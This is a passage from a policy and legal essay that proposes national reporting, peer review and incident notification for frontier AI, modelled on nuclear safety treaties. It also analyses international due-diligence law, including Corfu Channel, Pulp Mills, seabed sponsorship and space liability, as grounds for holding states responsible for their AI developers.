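In February 2015 the conference dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* lists as not legally binding. The declaration contains much of what the Swiss wanted for new plants and calls for regular safety assessments and reasonable improvements at old ones. It does not require outside review of regulators.

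The declaration has had some effect, because members report on it as they do on the treaty. It also applied to every member at once, because parliaments did not have to ratify it. At the 2026 meeting the members reaffirmed its principles and concluded that their practice still followed those principles, but they based this conclusion on their own national reports.

As the technology changed, governments could revise a similar declaration on AI more easily than a treaty. The defeat of the Swiss proposal also shows how much a review system depends on the states with the most to lose from it. The United States, which has the largest reactor fleet, resisted a binding rule written after a disaster. It is also home to most frontier AI developers, and no comparable AI disaster has yet put pressure on it to accept binding rules.

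### A plant outside its state's control

The convention assumes that the state with jurisdiction over a plant can also give orders there. Ukraine has been unable to do this at Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, since Russian forces seized it in March 2022, and the Ukrainian regulator can no longer enter the site.

Before the 2026 meeting, Russia submitted a national report that claimed jurisdiction over the plant. Euratom, the European atomic energy body, and every EU member state except Hungary condemned this in a joint statement supported by 11 other countries, including Japan and Canada. The statement listed ten articles that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling, including the duties to inspect plants and to have an effective regulator. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant.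 It warned that the whole peer review would lose integrity if a state could report on an installation that it neither lawfully owned nor regulated.

Ukraine still wrote a national report and asked other members 276 questions. It told them that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant. The summary report records this without naming Ukraine and adds in a footnote that some members disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia. Every member, including Russia, had to agree to the text, so a stronger passage was unlikely. The states behind the joint statement welcomed that the summary mentioned the situation at all.

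Meanwhile, the plant remains in danger. European regulators warned in the *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026* (2026) that the plant had repeatedly lost all grid power, and that nuclear plants are not designed to run on emergency diesel generators for long. The most practical international help has come from IAEA experts stationed at the site, whom the agency sent under its own authority rather than under the convention.

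A state could lose control of an AI model in a similar way if a foreign government stole its weights or an army captured a data centre. The home state should then report the loss, explain how it had guarded the weights and tell others what the model can do, but it should not have to answer for what the thief does next. Other states should refuse to treat the thief as the model's supervisor, even if it offers to report on the model.

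### Telling the neighbours at once

A review every three years is far too slow for an emergency, and meetings can be delayed. The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, so members held none between 2017 and 2023.

Emergencies fall under a separate treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. If an accident could spread significant radiation across a border, the state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It has to tell them what happened, when and exactly where, even if it does not yet know the cause.

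Even this duty leaves room for delay. When Japan released contaminated water into the sea in April 2011, Čavoški writes, it sent the notification several minutes after the discharge had begun. It took two days to tell the Chinese, South Korean and Russian embassies about the likely impact. Those governments still learned early enough to complain and start their own monitoring while the events were under way.

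States with AI developers should have to report regularly on their supervision and also notify other states promptly of incidents. A report on state A's supervision three years later would not help the patients in state B's hospitals. A should tell B within hours which model was involved, what it appeared to be doing and how to block it.

Defining the trigger for a warning would be harder than in nuclear safety, where instruments can detect a release. A reasonable initial list would include theft of a frontier model's weights, a model operating on other people's computers outside its developer's control, and the failure of a major safeguard on a product that people abroad can use. If any of the contractors were abroad, the third item would have covered the filters that Anthropic left off for eleven months. Some warnings would turn out to be unnecessary, but sending them would be better than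 waiting for certainty.

### What an AI national report should contain

The nuclear reports suggest what to ask home states about AI and what to do differently. The table sets out a possible report. The report would include more figures than the nuclear convention requires, because the lack of indicators was one of the main complaints in GAO's survey.

| Part | What the home state would report | Who could read it |
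|---|---|---|
| Powers | Who can inspect a developer or stop a model, and who can overrule that decision | Everyone |
| Regulator | Budget, technical staff, vacancies, and examiners who left to join a developer | Everyone |
| Models | How many models exceed an agreed level of capability, including those in internal use | Totals for everyone, details for reviewers |
| Inspections | Visits, orders, problems found and the time companies took to fix them | Totals for everyone, details for reviewers |
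| Safeguards | Which safeguards inspectors tested, how often they failed and for how long | Reviewers at first, everyone once the company has fixed the problem |
| Incidents | Serious incidents in any country, when the regulator learned of them and when it told other states | Everyone, after a delay if necessary |
| Earlier findings | What the state has done about each one | Everyone |

The regulator would write the report. Developers would contribute, as nuclear operators do, but the regulator should state where it disagrees with them. If METR's review of Anthropic had been part of such a report, other governments could have read both the company's claim that risk was low and the evaluators' reasons for doubting the evidence.

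The number of problems a regulator finds can also mislead, because one that finds many may be looking harder than others. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to how long serious problems stay unfixed and whether they recur. They can learn more from an unfilled chief inspector post than from a page about the government's commitment to safety.

Model releases come too quickly for the nuclear timetable. A leading developer could replace its best model more than once in the seven and a half months between a nuclear report and the meeting where countries discuss it. But regulators change much more slowly than models, so a question such as "When did you last order a company to delay a release?" will still be worth asking after three new models have come out.

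An annual report on the regulator would therefore be frequent enough. Whenever a developer released a major model or began using one internally, the regulator could add a one- or two-page notice stating what it had checked and what conditions it had set. The cost need not be high. GAO put the IAEA's expenses for the 2008 nuclear meeting at nearly $118,000 and the American government's at about $725,000, including preparation.

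### Secrets

Home states would want to leave a lot out of these reports, sometimes for good reason. Describing a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed would help attackers. The reports could also reveal trade secrets to governments whose own companies compete with the developer.

An AI agreement could copy Article 27 and let states mark information as confidential, but this would work less well than it does for reactors. Dozens of governments would receive the confidential version. Some of them have intelligence services that would want to know how a rival's best model works, so a home state would have to assume that anything it shared would leak.

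The confidential version should therefore contain little that would help anyone build or attack a model. Reviewers mostly need to know who carried out a test, whether the regulator checked the results and what it did about them. They can do without the test questions and technical details of the model. The review would be less thorough as a result, because reviewers could not repeat the regulator's analysis.

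Governments will be tempted to use secrecy to hide poor supervision. The United States already relies on classified tests to decide which models qualify for its voluntary reviews. A home state should have to list the questions it declined to answer and choose a reason from categories agreed beforehand, much as Anthropic and METR have done for redactions. Security would be a weak reason for refusing to explain who can stop a model.

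The IAEA's practice of publishing reports unless the state objects is worth keeping. States should also publish their written answers. Few nuclear states did so at the time of GAO's review, although the answers contained a lot of information. The discussions at the meeting could stay private to preserve some of the candour that regulators say they value.

### Company reports and joint tests

Developers can already report internationally on their own conduct. In 2023, through talks known as the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, protect their systems and deal with incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took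 part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

The common questions make it easier to compare companies, but the OECD does not verify the answers, and states do not report at all. A developer could describe its safety work honestly and in full while its home government employed nobody to check it. The framework would be more useful as a source for national reports. A regulator could attach each company's answers and say which ones it had verified.

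National AI institutes test models together, whereas states under the Convention review one another's reports. Ten members, including the American, British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes, launched an international network for joint testing in November 2024. In a first exercise, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

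That early finding matters for peer review because when two regulators reach opposite conclusions about a model, one of them may be careless, or they may just have set up their tests differently. Joint testing can help reviewers tell which, and it trains people who could later review another country's regulator. But the early exercises used models that anyone could download, so the testers did not need a developer's permission. The exercises also did not test whether a home state can make a developer fix what the testers find. China, the most important home state after the United States, does not belong to the network.

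### Who could review whom

The nuclear convention has 37 parties with nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or shut down, enough for every country group to include several experienced regulators. Applied to AI, the same rules would put the United States and China in separate groups, and neither group would contain another state with as many frontier developers.

A single group would suit AI better. If eight or ten home states submitted reports, a two-week meeting could give each of them most of a day. Delegations would not have to cover several groups at once, so every host state could attend every session.

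Still, few people would be qualified to challenge the home states on technical points. Britain could supply some of them, but its institute needs the consent of American companies to test their models, so it may hesitate to embarrass the government that oversees them. American and Chinese experts know enough to question each other's regulators, but each side would suspect the other of spying or of trying to slow it down.

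Much of the review requires experience of regulation more than knowledge of AI. A retired bank examiner from a country with no AI industry could ask to see the last ten orders a regulator had issued and check whether companies had obeyed them. An inspector who had worked at a nuclear plant could judge the significance of a regulator never having refused a request. Reviewers need AI specialists mainly to judge whether the regulator was right to accept a developer's safety argument. Host states could share a small team of these specialists, so that countries without their own would have questions to ask. A third of the nuclear convention's members asked no written questions in 2026, and the proportion could easily be higher for AI.

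The review should include visits, since a written report contains only what its author chose to include. To avoid repeating the mistakes of 2007, the visiting experts should see inspection records, decide for themselves how serious each finding is and return after a year to check what has changed. The home state could publish a reply but not edit the findings. Governments that resisted compulsory expert review of nuclear regulators would probably resist this too. They might accept visits by invitation at first, as they did in nuclear safety, where GAO found that states faced peer pressure to host them.

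National reports and peer review are worth adopting for AI because they cost little and would give other governments information they cannot get now. They would not make a reluctant home state act. Host states could add some pressure by keeping a developer's models out of sensitive uses if its home state filed no report, left questions unanswered or ignored serious findings for years. The United States has no AI regulator and would have to say so under the heading "Regulator", but it could submit a first report without passing a new law.

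## Due diligence: what states already owe for private conduct

General international law sometimes gives a country that suffers harm a claim against a state that supervises its companies badly. National reports and peer review can embarrass that state, but they don't create such a claim.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules of attribution in its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as statements of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states.

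A state is responsible for what its ministries, courts and armies do, even when an official disobeys orders. A private company is not part of the state, but its conduct counts as the state's in three main situations.

Under Article 5, the state answers for a company's conduct when the law has given the company governmental authority and the company is using that authority. If a railway company has police powers, the state answers for the company's arrests but not for its ticket sales. A business licence does not make the state answerable, because it gives the company no governmental authority.

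Article 8 covers a company that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, interprets control strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, armed and trained the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that American officials effectively controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. Funding a company or buying its shares therefore does not make a government responsible for everything the company does.

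Under Article 11, a state also answers for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. The best-known example is the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ held that the militants were not acting for Iran when they stormed the building on November 4, 1979. But the occupation became Iran's own act soon afterward, when Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, approved it and declared that it would continue until the United States met his demands.

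The Court also held Iran responsible for the first day, when the militants were acting privately, because Iran itself had failed to stop the attack. It had a duty to protect the embassy, knew it was under attack and had the means to help, but did nothing. Most private business, including AI development, falls outside all three rules of attribution, so a claim would have to rest on a similar failure by the state.

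### From a warship to a smelter

Lawyers call due diligence an obligation of conduct because a state meets it by making a proper effort, even if that effort fails.

Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current work on due diligence, said in a talk that the term became prominent through a dispute over a private shipyard (Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*). During the American Civil War, a company in Birkenhead, England, built a warship for the Confederacy, although Britain was neutral. The American minister in London warned the British government and sent evidence, but the ship had sailed by the time officials decided to seize it. The ship, named the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed more than sixty merchant ships.

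In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed to let arbitrators decide whether Britain had used "due diligence" to stop the *Alabama* and similar ships. The arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. They rejected Britain's excuse that its laws had given officials too little power to act. They also held that a neutral government's care should be proportional to the risk its failure would create for the countries at war. Both points still matter, especially the one about weak laws, because otherwise a government could avoid the duty by never giving itself the power to regulate.

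The *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada concerned sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, which had drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It set limits on the smelter's emissions and ordered the company to keep records of them.

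*Trail Smelter* established that a state could have to answer to its neighbour for a private factory operating lawfully on its territory. But the case is weaker support for a duty of due diligence than its fame suggests. Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal decide what it should pay for any damage, so the tribunal did not have to find that Canadian officials had been careless.

### What a state knew and what it could do

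In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Court held that no state may "knowingly" let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

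*Corfu Channel* made knowledge central to the duty. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that the presence of a danger on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the government knew about it. But a foreign government can rarely collect evidence inside another country, so the Court let Britain rely on inference to show that Albania knew about the mines. Albania had watched the strait closely, and its lookouts could hardly have missed someone laying them.

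In *Bosnia v Serbia* (2007), the ICJ considered a state's influence over people outside its territory. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court held that the forces were not part of the Serbian state and that Serbia had not directed or effectively controlled the killings, so the genocide was not Serbia's act. It still found that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. Serbia's leaders had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than anyone else did and knew there was a serious risk of genocide, but could not show that they had done anything to prevent it.

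The Court held that a state has to use the means reasonably available to it, even if they might not have been enough, so Serbia could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the killers would have ignored it. In deciding what Serbia should have done, the Court considered how far Serbia was from the killings and how strong its ties were to the killers.

### Laws, inspections and prior assessment

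*Pulp Mills* (2010) was about ordinary industrial regulation. Uruguay had authorised two foreign-owned pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance" and exercise administrative control over public and private operators. It also required an environmental impact assessment before any planned project goes ahead that may do significant harm across a border.

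Argentina won only part of the case. Uruguay had broken a treaty by authorising the mills before properly informing the two countries' river commission. But Argentina had not proved that the one completed mill polluted the river unlawfully. The Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle it and treated the finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy.

In July 2025 the ICJ gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and courts use them as authoritative guides to binding law. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) describes the duty to regulate private actors as the opinion's "golden thread". For example, a state can be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions from private companies under its jurisdiction. It cannot excuse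 itself on the grounds that many other countries' companies also contribute to the harm.

The Court's 2025 opinion also clarified that failing to take appropriate action to protect the climate can be wrongful whether or not it causes harm. Law professor Jutta Brunnée argues in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that *Pulp Mills* and a later case had seemed to require actual harm. The duty to prevent genocide is different, because the Court held in *Bosnia v Serbia* that a state breaches it only if a genocide takes place. Where a breach does not require harm, other states can demand better supervision before a disaster.

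### The elements of the duty

A state owes a duty of due diligence only if it has jurisdiction or control over the source of the danger. It normally has jurisdiction over activities on its own territory, and it can also regulate some of what its companies do abroad. Two states can owe the duty at once if a company has its managers in one and its factory in the other.

The duty also requires that the state knew, or should have known, about the risk. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, calls for closer study of this "ought to have known" standard in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026). Oyarzábal notes that the duty has historically included the vigilance expected of good government, and that a state should know more as technology improves. But a state does not have to watch everything. According to UNIDIR, a UN expert group on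 cybersecurity concluded in 2021 that the corresponding voluntary norm did not require governments to monitor all computer activity on their territory.

For the risk itself, lawyers often turn to a second set of articles, on preventing harm across borders, which the International Law Commission (2001) adopted in the same year as those on responsibility. These prevention articles cover lawful activities that could cause significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". The harm must be more than detectable but need not be catastrophic. The risk can be a high probability of significant harm, as with a factory that will probably kill fish downstream in another state every summer, or a low probability of disaster, as with a dam that has a tiny chance of collapsing and flooding a foreign city.

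The state must then take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. Under the prevention articles, it should require operators to get authorisation and base its decision on an assessment of the risk. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state should notify the countries likely to suffer it and wait up to six months for their response before authorising the activity. If any of the countries involved requests it, they should then consult to look for acceptable precautions. If talks fail, the state of origin can still authorise the activity, but it must take the other countries' interests into account.

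The ICJ held in its climate opinion that states must do more to prevent harm the more probable and serious it is. A government fails in its duty if it ignores plausible signs of serious or irreversible harm because the science is incomplete. New knowledge can also make old precautions inadequate. A filter that was the best available when a plant opened may be poor protection twenty years later.

The diligence required of a state also depends on its capacity, so a rich state with many specialists has to do more than a poor one with few. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by a private association of legal scholars, lists capacity, available technology and international rules among the factors that determine the standard. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) also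 lists the vulnerability of those whom the duty protects.

The flexibility is sensible, but it can make the duty hard to apply. Ridings points out that the ICJ called the standard for climate harm "stringent" without explaining how a stringent standard differs from an ordinary one. Two competent lawyers could agree on every fact about a regulator and still disagree about whether it had done enough. A government can reduce that uncertainty by showing that it followed an accepted technical standard, if there is one.

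### A duty of its own, or a measure of other duties?

Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is a duty in its own right or only a way to measure how carefully a state has carried out some other duty.

Suppose criminals rent computers in one country and use them to wipe another country's pension records. If due diligence is a free-standing duty, the second country can rely on *Corfu Channel* to argue that the first knew its territory was being used to violate another state's rights and failed to act. The second country would still have to name the right that the criminals' conduct violated. If due diligence is only a standard, the second country has to find a separate duty of prevention that covers the wiping of records, and it might not find one.

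There is support both for treating due diligence as a duty in itself and for treating it as a standard attached to other duties. Ridings says many governments have used the *Corfu Channel* wording to explain how international law applies to cyberspace, and sees this as a revival of the first view. But UNIDIR reports that states still disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. In the climate opinion, the ICJ described due diligence as "a standard of conduct" and attached it to the duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Ridings says most scholars had come to prefer this second view by the early 2000s.

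Oyarzábal suggests a middle position, in which the rule against allowing harmful activities is the broad foundation and the duty of prevention is its more detailed form in environmental law. Due diligence would then be the test of whether a state had met the duty of prevention. This leaves open how much of environmental law's detail applies in other fields.

International lawyers distinguish primary rules, which tell states what to do, from secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible and what it then owes. Most treat due diligence as a primary rule. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes making it a secondary rule as well, so that it could help determine a state's responsibility for private conduct in any field. Governments have not adopted this proposal.

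The disagreement will not end soon. The International Law Association, a private body, set up a study group to compare how different fields use due diligence (French and Stephens (2014), in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). According to Oyarzábal, the group ended because it lacked a workable method. The UN's International Law Commission took up the topic in 2025 and discussed Ridings's first report in July 2026. Its *Due diligence in international law* (2026) lists the work as still in progress.

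A country seeking a remedy is safest relying on a specific duty that both states accept. The *Corfu Channel* duty is a reasonable second argument, but a court might not apply it to a new kind of harm.

### Nauru's question about the seabed

The fullest judicial account of a state's duties regarding a private contractor came about because a small country was worried about how much it might have to pay. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to explore or mine it needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's members. It also needs a sponsoring state, which vouches for the company and must supervise it.

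In 2008 the Pacific island states of Nauru and Tonga sponsored two companies connected with Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian mining business. Nauru had about 10,000 people and could not have paid for a serious accident on the ocean floor, so it wanted to know how much it was risking. In 2010 the International Seabed Authority put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Chamber's eleven judges answered unanimously on February 1, 2011.

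The convention makes a sponsoring state responsible for ensuring that its contractor follows the rules. The judges decided that this was a duty of due diligence, which does not require the state to guarantee the contractor's behaviour. The state had to "deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The judges expected more care for riskier activities, so a state would have to supervise mining more closely than prospecting.

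The sponsoring state also has duties that do not depend on how the contractor behaves. For example, it must help the Authority control seabed activities, take precautions when the scientific evidence is uncertain, and make sure that people can seek compensation in its courts. Its duty of care includes making sure that the contractor assesses the environmental impact of its work.

A state cannot meet these duties just by signing a contract with the company. The Chamber held that the state must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures, keep them in force for as long as the company's contract with the Authority lasts, and review them from time to time. Other states could see from public law what the company had to do and what penalties it faced, whereas a private agreement with the state might stay secret.

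The state's rules to protect the sea must be at least as strict as the Authority's. The Chamber suggested that national law might also cover a contractor's finances and technical ability. The state needs a way to supervise the contractor actively, so even a good statute would not be enough if officials never enforced it. The Chamber left each state to choose its own institutions, as long as its measures were reasonable and it had considered the options in good faith.

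### What a careful sponsor does not have to pay

The answer on liability was fairly reassuring for Nauru. A sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage. The judges refused to presume the causal link, so the claimant has to prove it. If the state has taken every necessary and appropriate measure and the contractor still causes a spill, only the contractor is liable.

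The state's liability is separate from the contractor's. Suppose a spill does $500 million of damage and the contractor has only $50 million. If the state's failure to inspect caused part of the damage, the state owes compensation for that part. If it supervised the contractor properly, it owes nothing, and the victims may never recover the other $450 million.

The judges acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover such losses. Later drafts of the Authority's mining regulations included an environmental compensation fund. Companies in this industry may well run out of money. Nautilus, which owned Tonga's contractor, became insolvent in 2019 before mining anything commercially.

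The United Nations introduction to the Commission's prevention articles describes a similar gap in general international law, where state responsibility does not cover harm from lawful acts done with due care. In 2006 the Commission proposed principles to address this gap, under which states should make operators liable without proof of fault and require them to carry insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state should ensure that more is available. But the principles are not binding, and a government can supervise a company well without setting up a fund.

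The gap has a practical justification, because without it a country like Nauru would have to turn down every contractor or risk bankruptcy. But a fishing community that loses its livelihood then needs a separate arrangement to make sure it is compensated.

### Sponsoring states of convenience

Nauru had argued that the law should take account of a developing country's limited means. The Chamber held that the same basic duties apply to rich and poor sponsoring states. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict regulation. The judges warned that the spread of "sponsoring States of convenience" would undermine protection of the sea. The phrase alludes to ships that fly the flag of a country with lax rules.

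The judges did make some allowance for limited capacity. A state with more advanced science might have to take more precautions. They also thought developing countries should get help with training and technology. This is a sensible compromise. A poor state can use simpler methods, but it should not sponsor an activity it cannot supervise at all.

The opinion did not end the risk of convenient sponsorship. The Metals Company, another Canadian business, later came to own both contractors behind Nauru's question. In April 2025 one of its American subsidiaries applied to the United States government for permission under American law to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, so it is not a sponsoring state under the treaty and does not owe the duties the Chamber described. Equal standards for sponsors therefore work only if companies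 cannot get permission from a government outside the treaty.

### Why space companies are different

States accepted a much broader responsibility in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The state must also authorise private activities and keep them under "continuing supervision". The clause was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in.

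On the usual reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a private company's breach of the treaty counts as its state's breach, even if the government inspected the company and acted on every warning. Some lawyers read the article more narrowly, and the treaty does not define the "national activities" for which it makes states responsible. Even so, the text goes well beyond the ordinary rules of attribution.

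In January 2018, a small American company, Swarm Technologies, launched four miniature satellites on an Indian rocket. The Federal Communications Commission had refused to authorise them because they might be too small to track reliably, and it later made the company pay $900,000. Nobody was hurt, but the United States would probably have had to answer for Swarm's activities under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, even though its own regulator had forbidden them.

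Under a 1972 convention, the launching state must also pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch or provides the territory or facility for it. For damage in space, the claimant has to prove fault.

The table compares the three regimes.

| | General due diligence | Seabed sponsorship | Outer space |
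|---|---|---|---|
| **The state was careful, but its company did harm** | The state is not responsible | The contractor pays, and the state does not | The launching state pays for damage on the ground. The state also answers if the company broke the Outer Space Treaty |
| **The state was careless, but no harm has followed** | Often a breach, as in the climate opinion, but not under the Genocide Convention | A breach, but the state owes no compensation under the convention | A breach of the duty to supervise |
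| **The state was careless, and harm followed** | The state must repair the harm its failure caused | The state pays for the damage its failure caused | The launching state pays for damage on the ground, with no need to prove carelessness |

Victims, at least those on the ground, are better off under the space rules. The state has more to lose, so it has reason to license companies carefully and require insurance. It also needs to be able to pay for a serious accident. The seabed rules let small countries take part, but they leave more of the risk with people who had no say in the project.

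### What a state owes after a breach

A state that is in breach of its duty must end the breach, which lawyers call cessation. A government that has failed to supervise a factory, for example, must start supervising it. If there is reason to expect a repeat, other states may also be entitled to assurances and guarantees, such as a new inspection law. These obligations can apply before anyone suffers damage.

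The state must also make full reparation for any injury its breach has caused. It should restore the earlier situation if possible and compensate for any financial losses that remain. For injury that cannot be valued in money, it may owe satisfaction, such as an apology or a formal admission of the breach. A state cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to meet these obligations, for example by arguing that its parliament never authorised the expense.

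Causation is often the hardest part of a due diligence claim to prove. The ICJ awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because it could not conclude with enough certainty that proper efforts would have stopped the killings. A regulator's critics would face the same difficulty in proving that one more inspection would have prevented an explosion.

Courts can shift the burden of proving causation to the state that failed to prevent harm. The International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for failing to prevent abuses by other armed groups in Ituri, a district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that Uganda had occupied. It required Uganda to show that particular injuries there had not resulted from this failure. In 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, which also covered harm by its own forces. But an occupying army has far more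 control over a district than a regulator has over a company, so other claimants cannot count on the same treatment.

States that have suffered no injury can sometimes act too. The duty to protect the climate is owed to all states, so any state may demand that another stop breaking it. But as Papadaki's *In a general manner* points out, uninjured states cannot seek reparation for themselves. They also still need a court with jurisdiction.

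### Why states rarely sue

More than half of the UN's members, including the United States, China and Russia, do not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction. A country can sue one of them there only if a particular treaty allows it or the government being sued agrees. A country that wins may also wait a long time for its money. The Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949 for the damage in the Corfu Channel, and Albania paid nothing until 1996. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment in the Nicaragua case.

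An injured state can also take countermeasures. It may press the state at fault to comply by temporarily suspending some of its own obligations towards that state, such as a trade concession. The response must be proportionate, and a state that misjudges the law commits a breach itself. A small country would also hesitate to take countermeasures against a large one.

Chernobyl was the clearest opportunity for a major claim. After the reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, fallout spread over much of Europe. Governments ordered farmers to destroy milk and vegetables, and Britain kept some restrictions on sheep until 2012. The Soviet authorities did not announce the accident until April 28, after monitors at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Under *Corfu Channel*, other countries could have argued that the Soviet Union had failed to warn them of a danger it knew about.

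Several governments considered claims against the Soviet Union over the Chernobyl accident or reserved the right to bring them, but none did. The Soviet Union did not belong to the treaties on nuclear liability and had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It also argued that other governments' precautions had been excessive. Lawyers could not be sure that a court would award the cost of food destroyed as a precaution. Governments with reactors of their own had reason to avoid a precedent, and many cared more about getting Soviet cooperation on safety.

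The duty may still be useful despite the absence of claims. States often settle disputes privately, and a government may regulate better because its lawyers have warned it about liability. But nobody can measure that effect, and a company's home state has little reason to fear liability when no court can hear the case.

Due diligence is a fair rule for judging a government that could have acted and did not. A state is not held responsible for bad luck, but it cannot escape responsibility by leaving its regulators without power. The rule is an unreliable source of compensation, because victims need a court and proof that better supervision would have prevented the harm. States that sponsor seabed mining have a clearer duty, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea identifies the responsible state and provides a tribunal that could explain what that state's laws must cover. States that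 want to rely on due diligence for another industry, including AI, should settle those matters before an accident and require companies to carry enough insurance to pay for one.

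## Whether the due-diligence duty covers frontier AI

No international court has decided whether a state owes due diligence over its AI developers. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. A government with a real claim would need more than "arguably". Its argument would have five premises:

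1. The home state has jurisdiction over the developer.
2. The developer's work risks significant harm of a kind the law protects other states against.
3. The home state knew of the risk or should have known.
4. Reasonable measures against the risk were available.
5. The home state did not take them.

If all five hold, the home state has broken its duty. To win compensation, the claimant must also prove that the breach caused its losses.

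### Jurisdiction over the developer

The first premise, that the state has jurisdiction over the activity, is rarely in doubt. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. OpenAI's managers and researchers work mainly in California, so the United States has jurisdiction over what they do.

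Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer managed in state A trains its model in a data centre in state C. Bank supervisors would make A mainly responsible. But under the Commission's articles, when jurisdictions compete, the state where the activity takes place has priority, here C. A probably owes the duty too, because it can regulate the managers who ordered the training, and the Commission expects states that share jurisdiction to comply separately and, where appropriate, together. A country that attracts data centres with cheap electricity may therefore take on a legal duty its officials have never considered.

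### Harm through "physical consequences"

The Commission's prevention articles are the most detailed account of what a state should do about a dangerous private activity, but they cover only harm from the activity's "physical consequences". They are also not a treaty (the General Assembly only took note of them, according to the United Nations introduction), so they bind states only where they reflect customary law.

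The Commission added the physical limit to keep the subject manageable by leaving out the effects of monetary and social policy, such as a rise in interest rates that bankrupts exporters in another country. The activity must have a physical quality that causes the harm through natural laws, without "an intervening policy decision". In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the stockpile blows up by accident, but not the risk that a government uses the weapons in a war.

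If a malfunctioning model shut down the hospitals in state B and patients died, the deaths would be physical harm that nobody decided to cause. The home state could argue that running a model is not a physical activity, because the danger comes from information rather than heat or poison. That is a fair reading of the wording, but it fits poorly with the Commission's purpose, which was to exclude economic policy. A model that disables a ventilator harms the patient about as directly as a gas leak would.

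Misuse fits the articles less well. If a gang uses the model to attack the hospitals, a human decision comes between the developer's work and the deaths, much as one does when a government uses stockpiled weapons. B could argue that a gang's crime is not a "policy decision", but the Commission's example suggests otherwise. The same problem would arise if a terrorist made a pathogen with a model's help, even though the harm would be physical.

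The articles probably do not cover purely digital damage, such as stolen source code. Costa Rica's government maintains that the customary duty of prevention also covers non-physical harm, including harm from disinformation campaigns, but one government's view is not enough to establish a customary rule.

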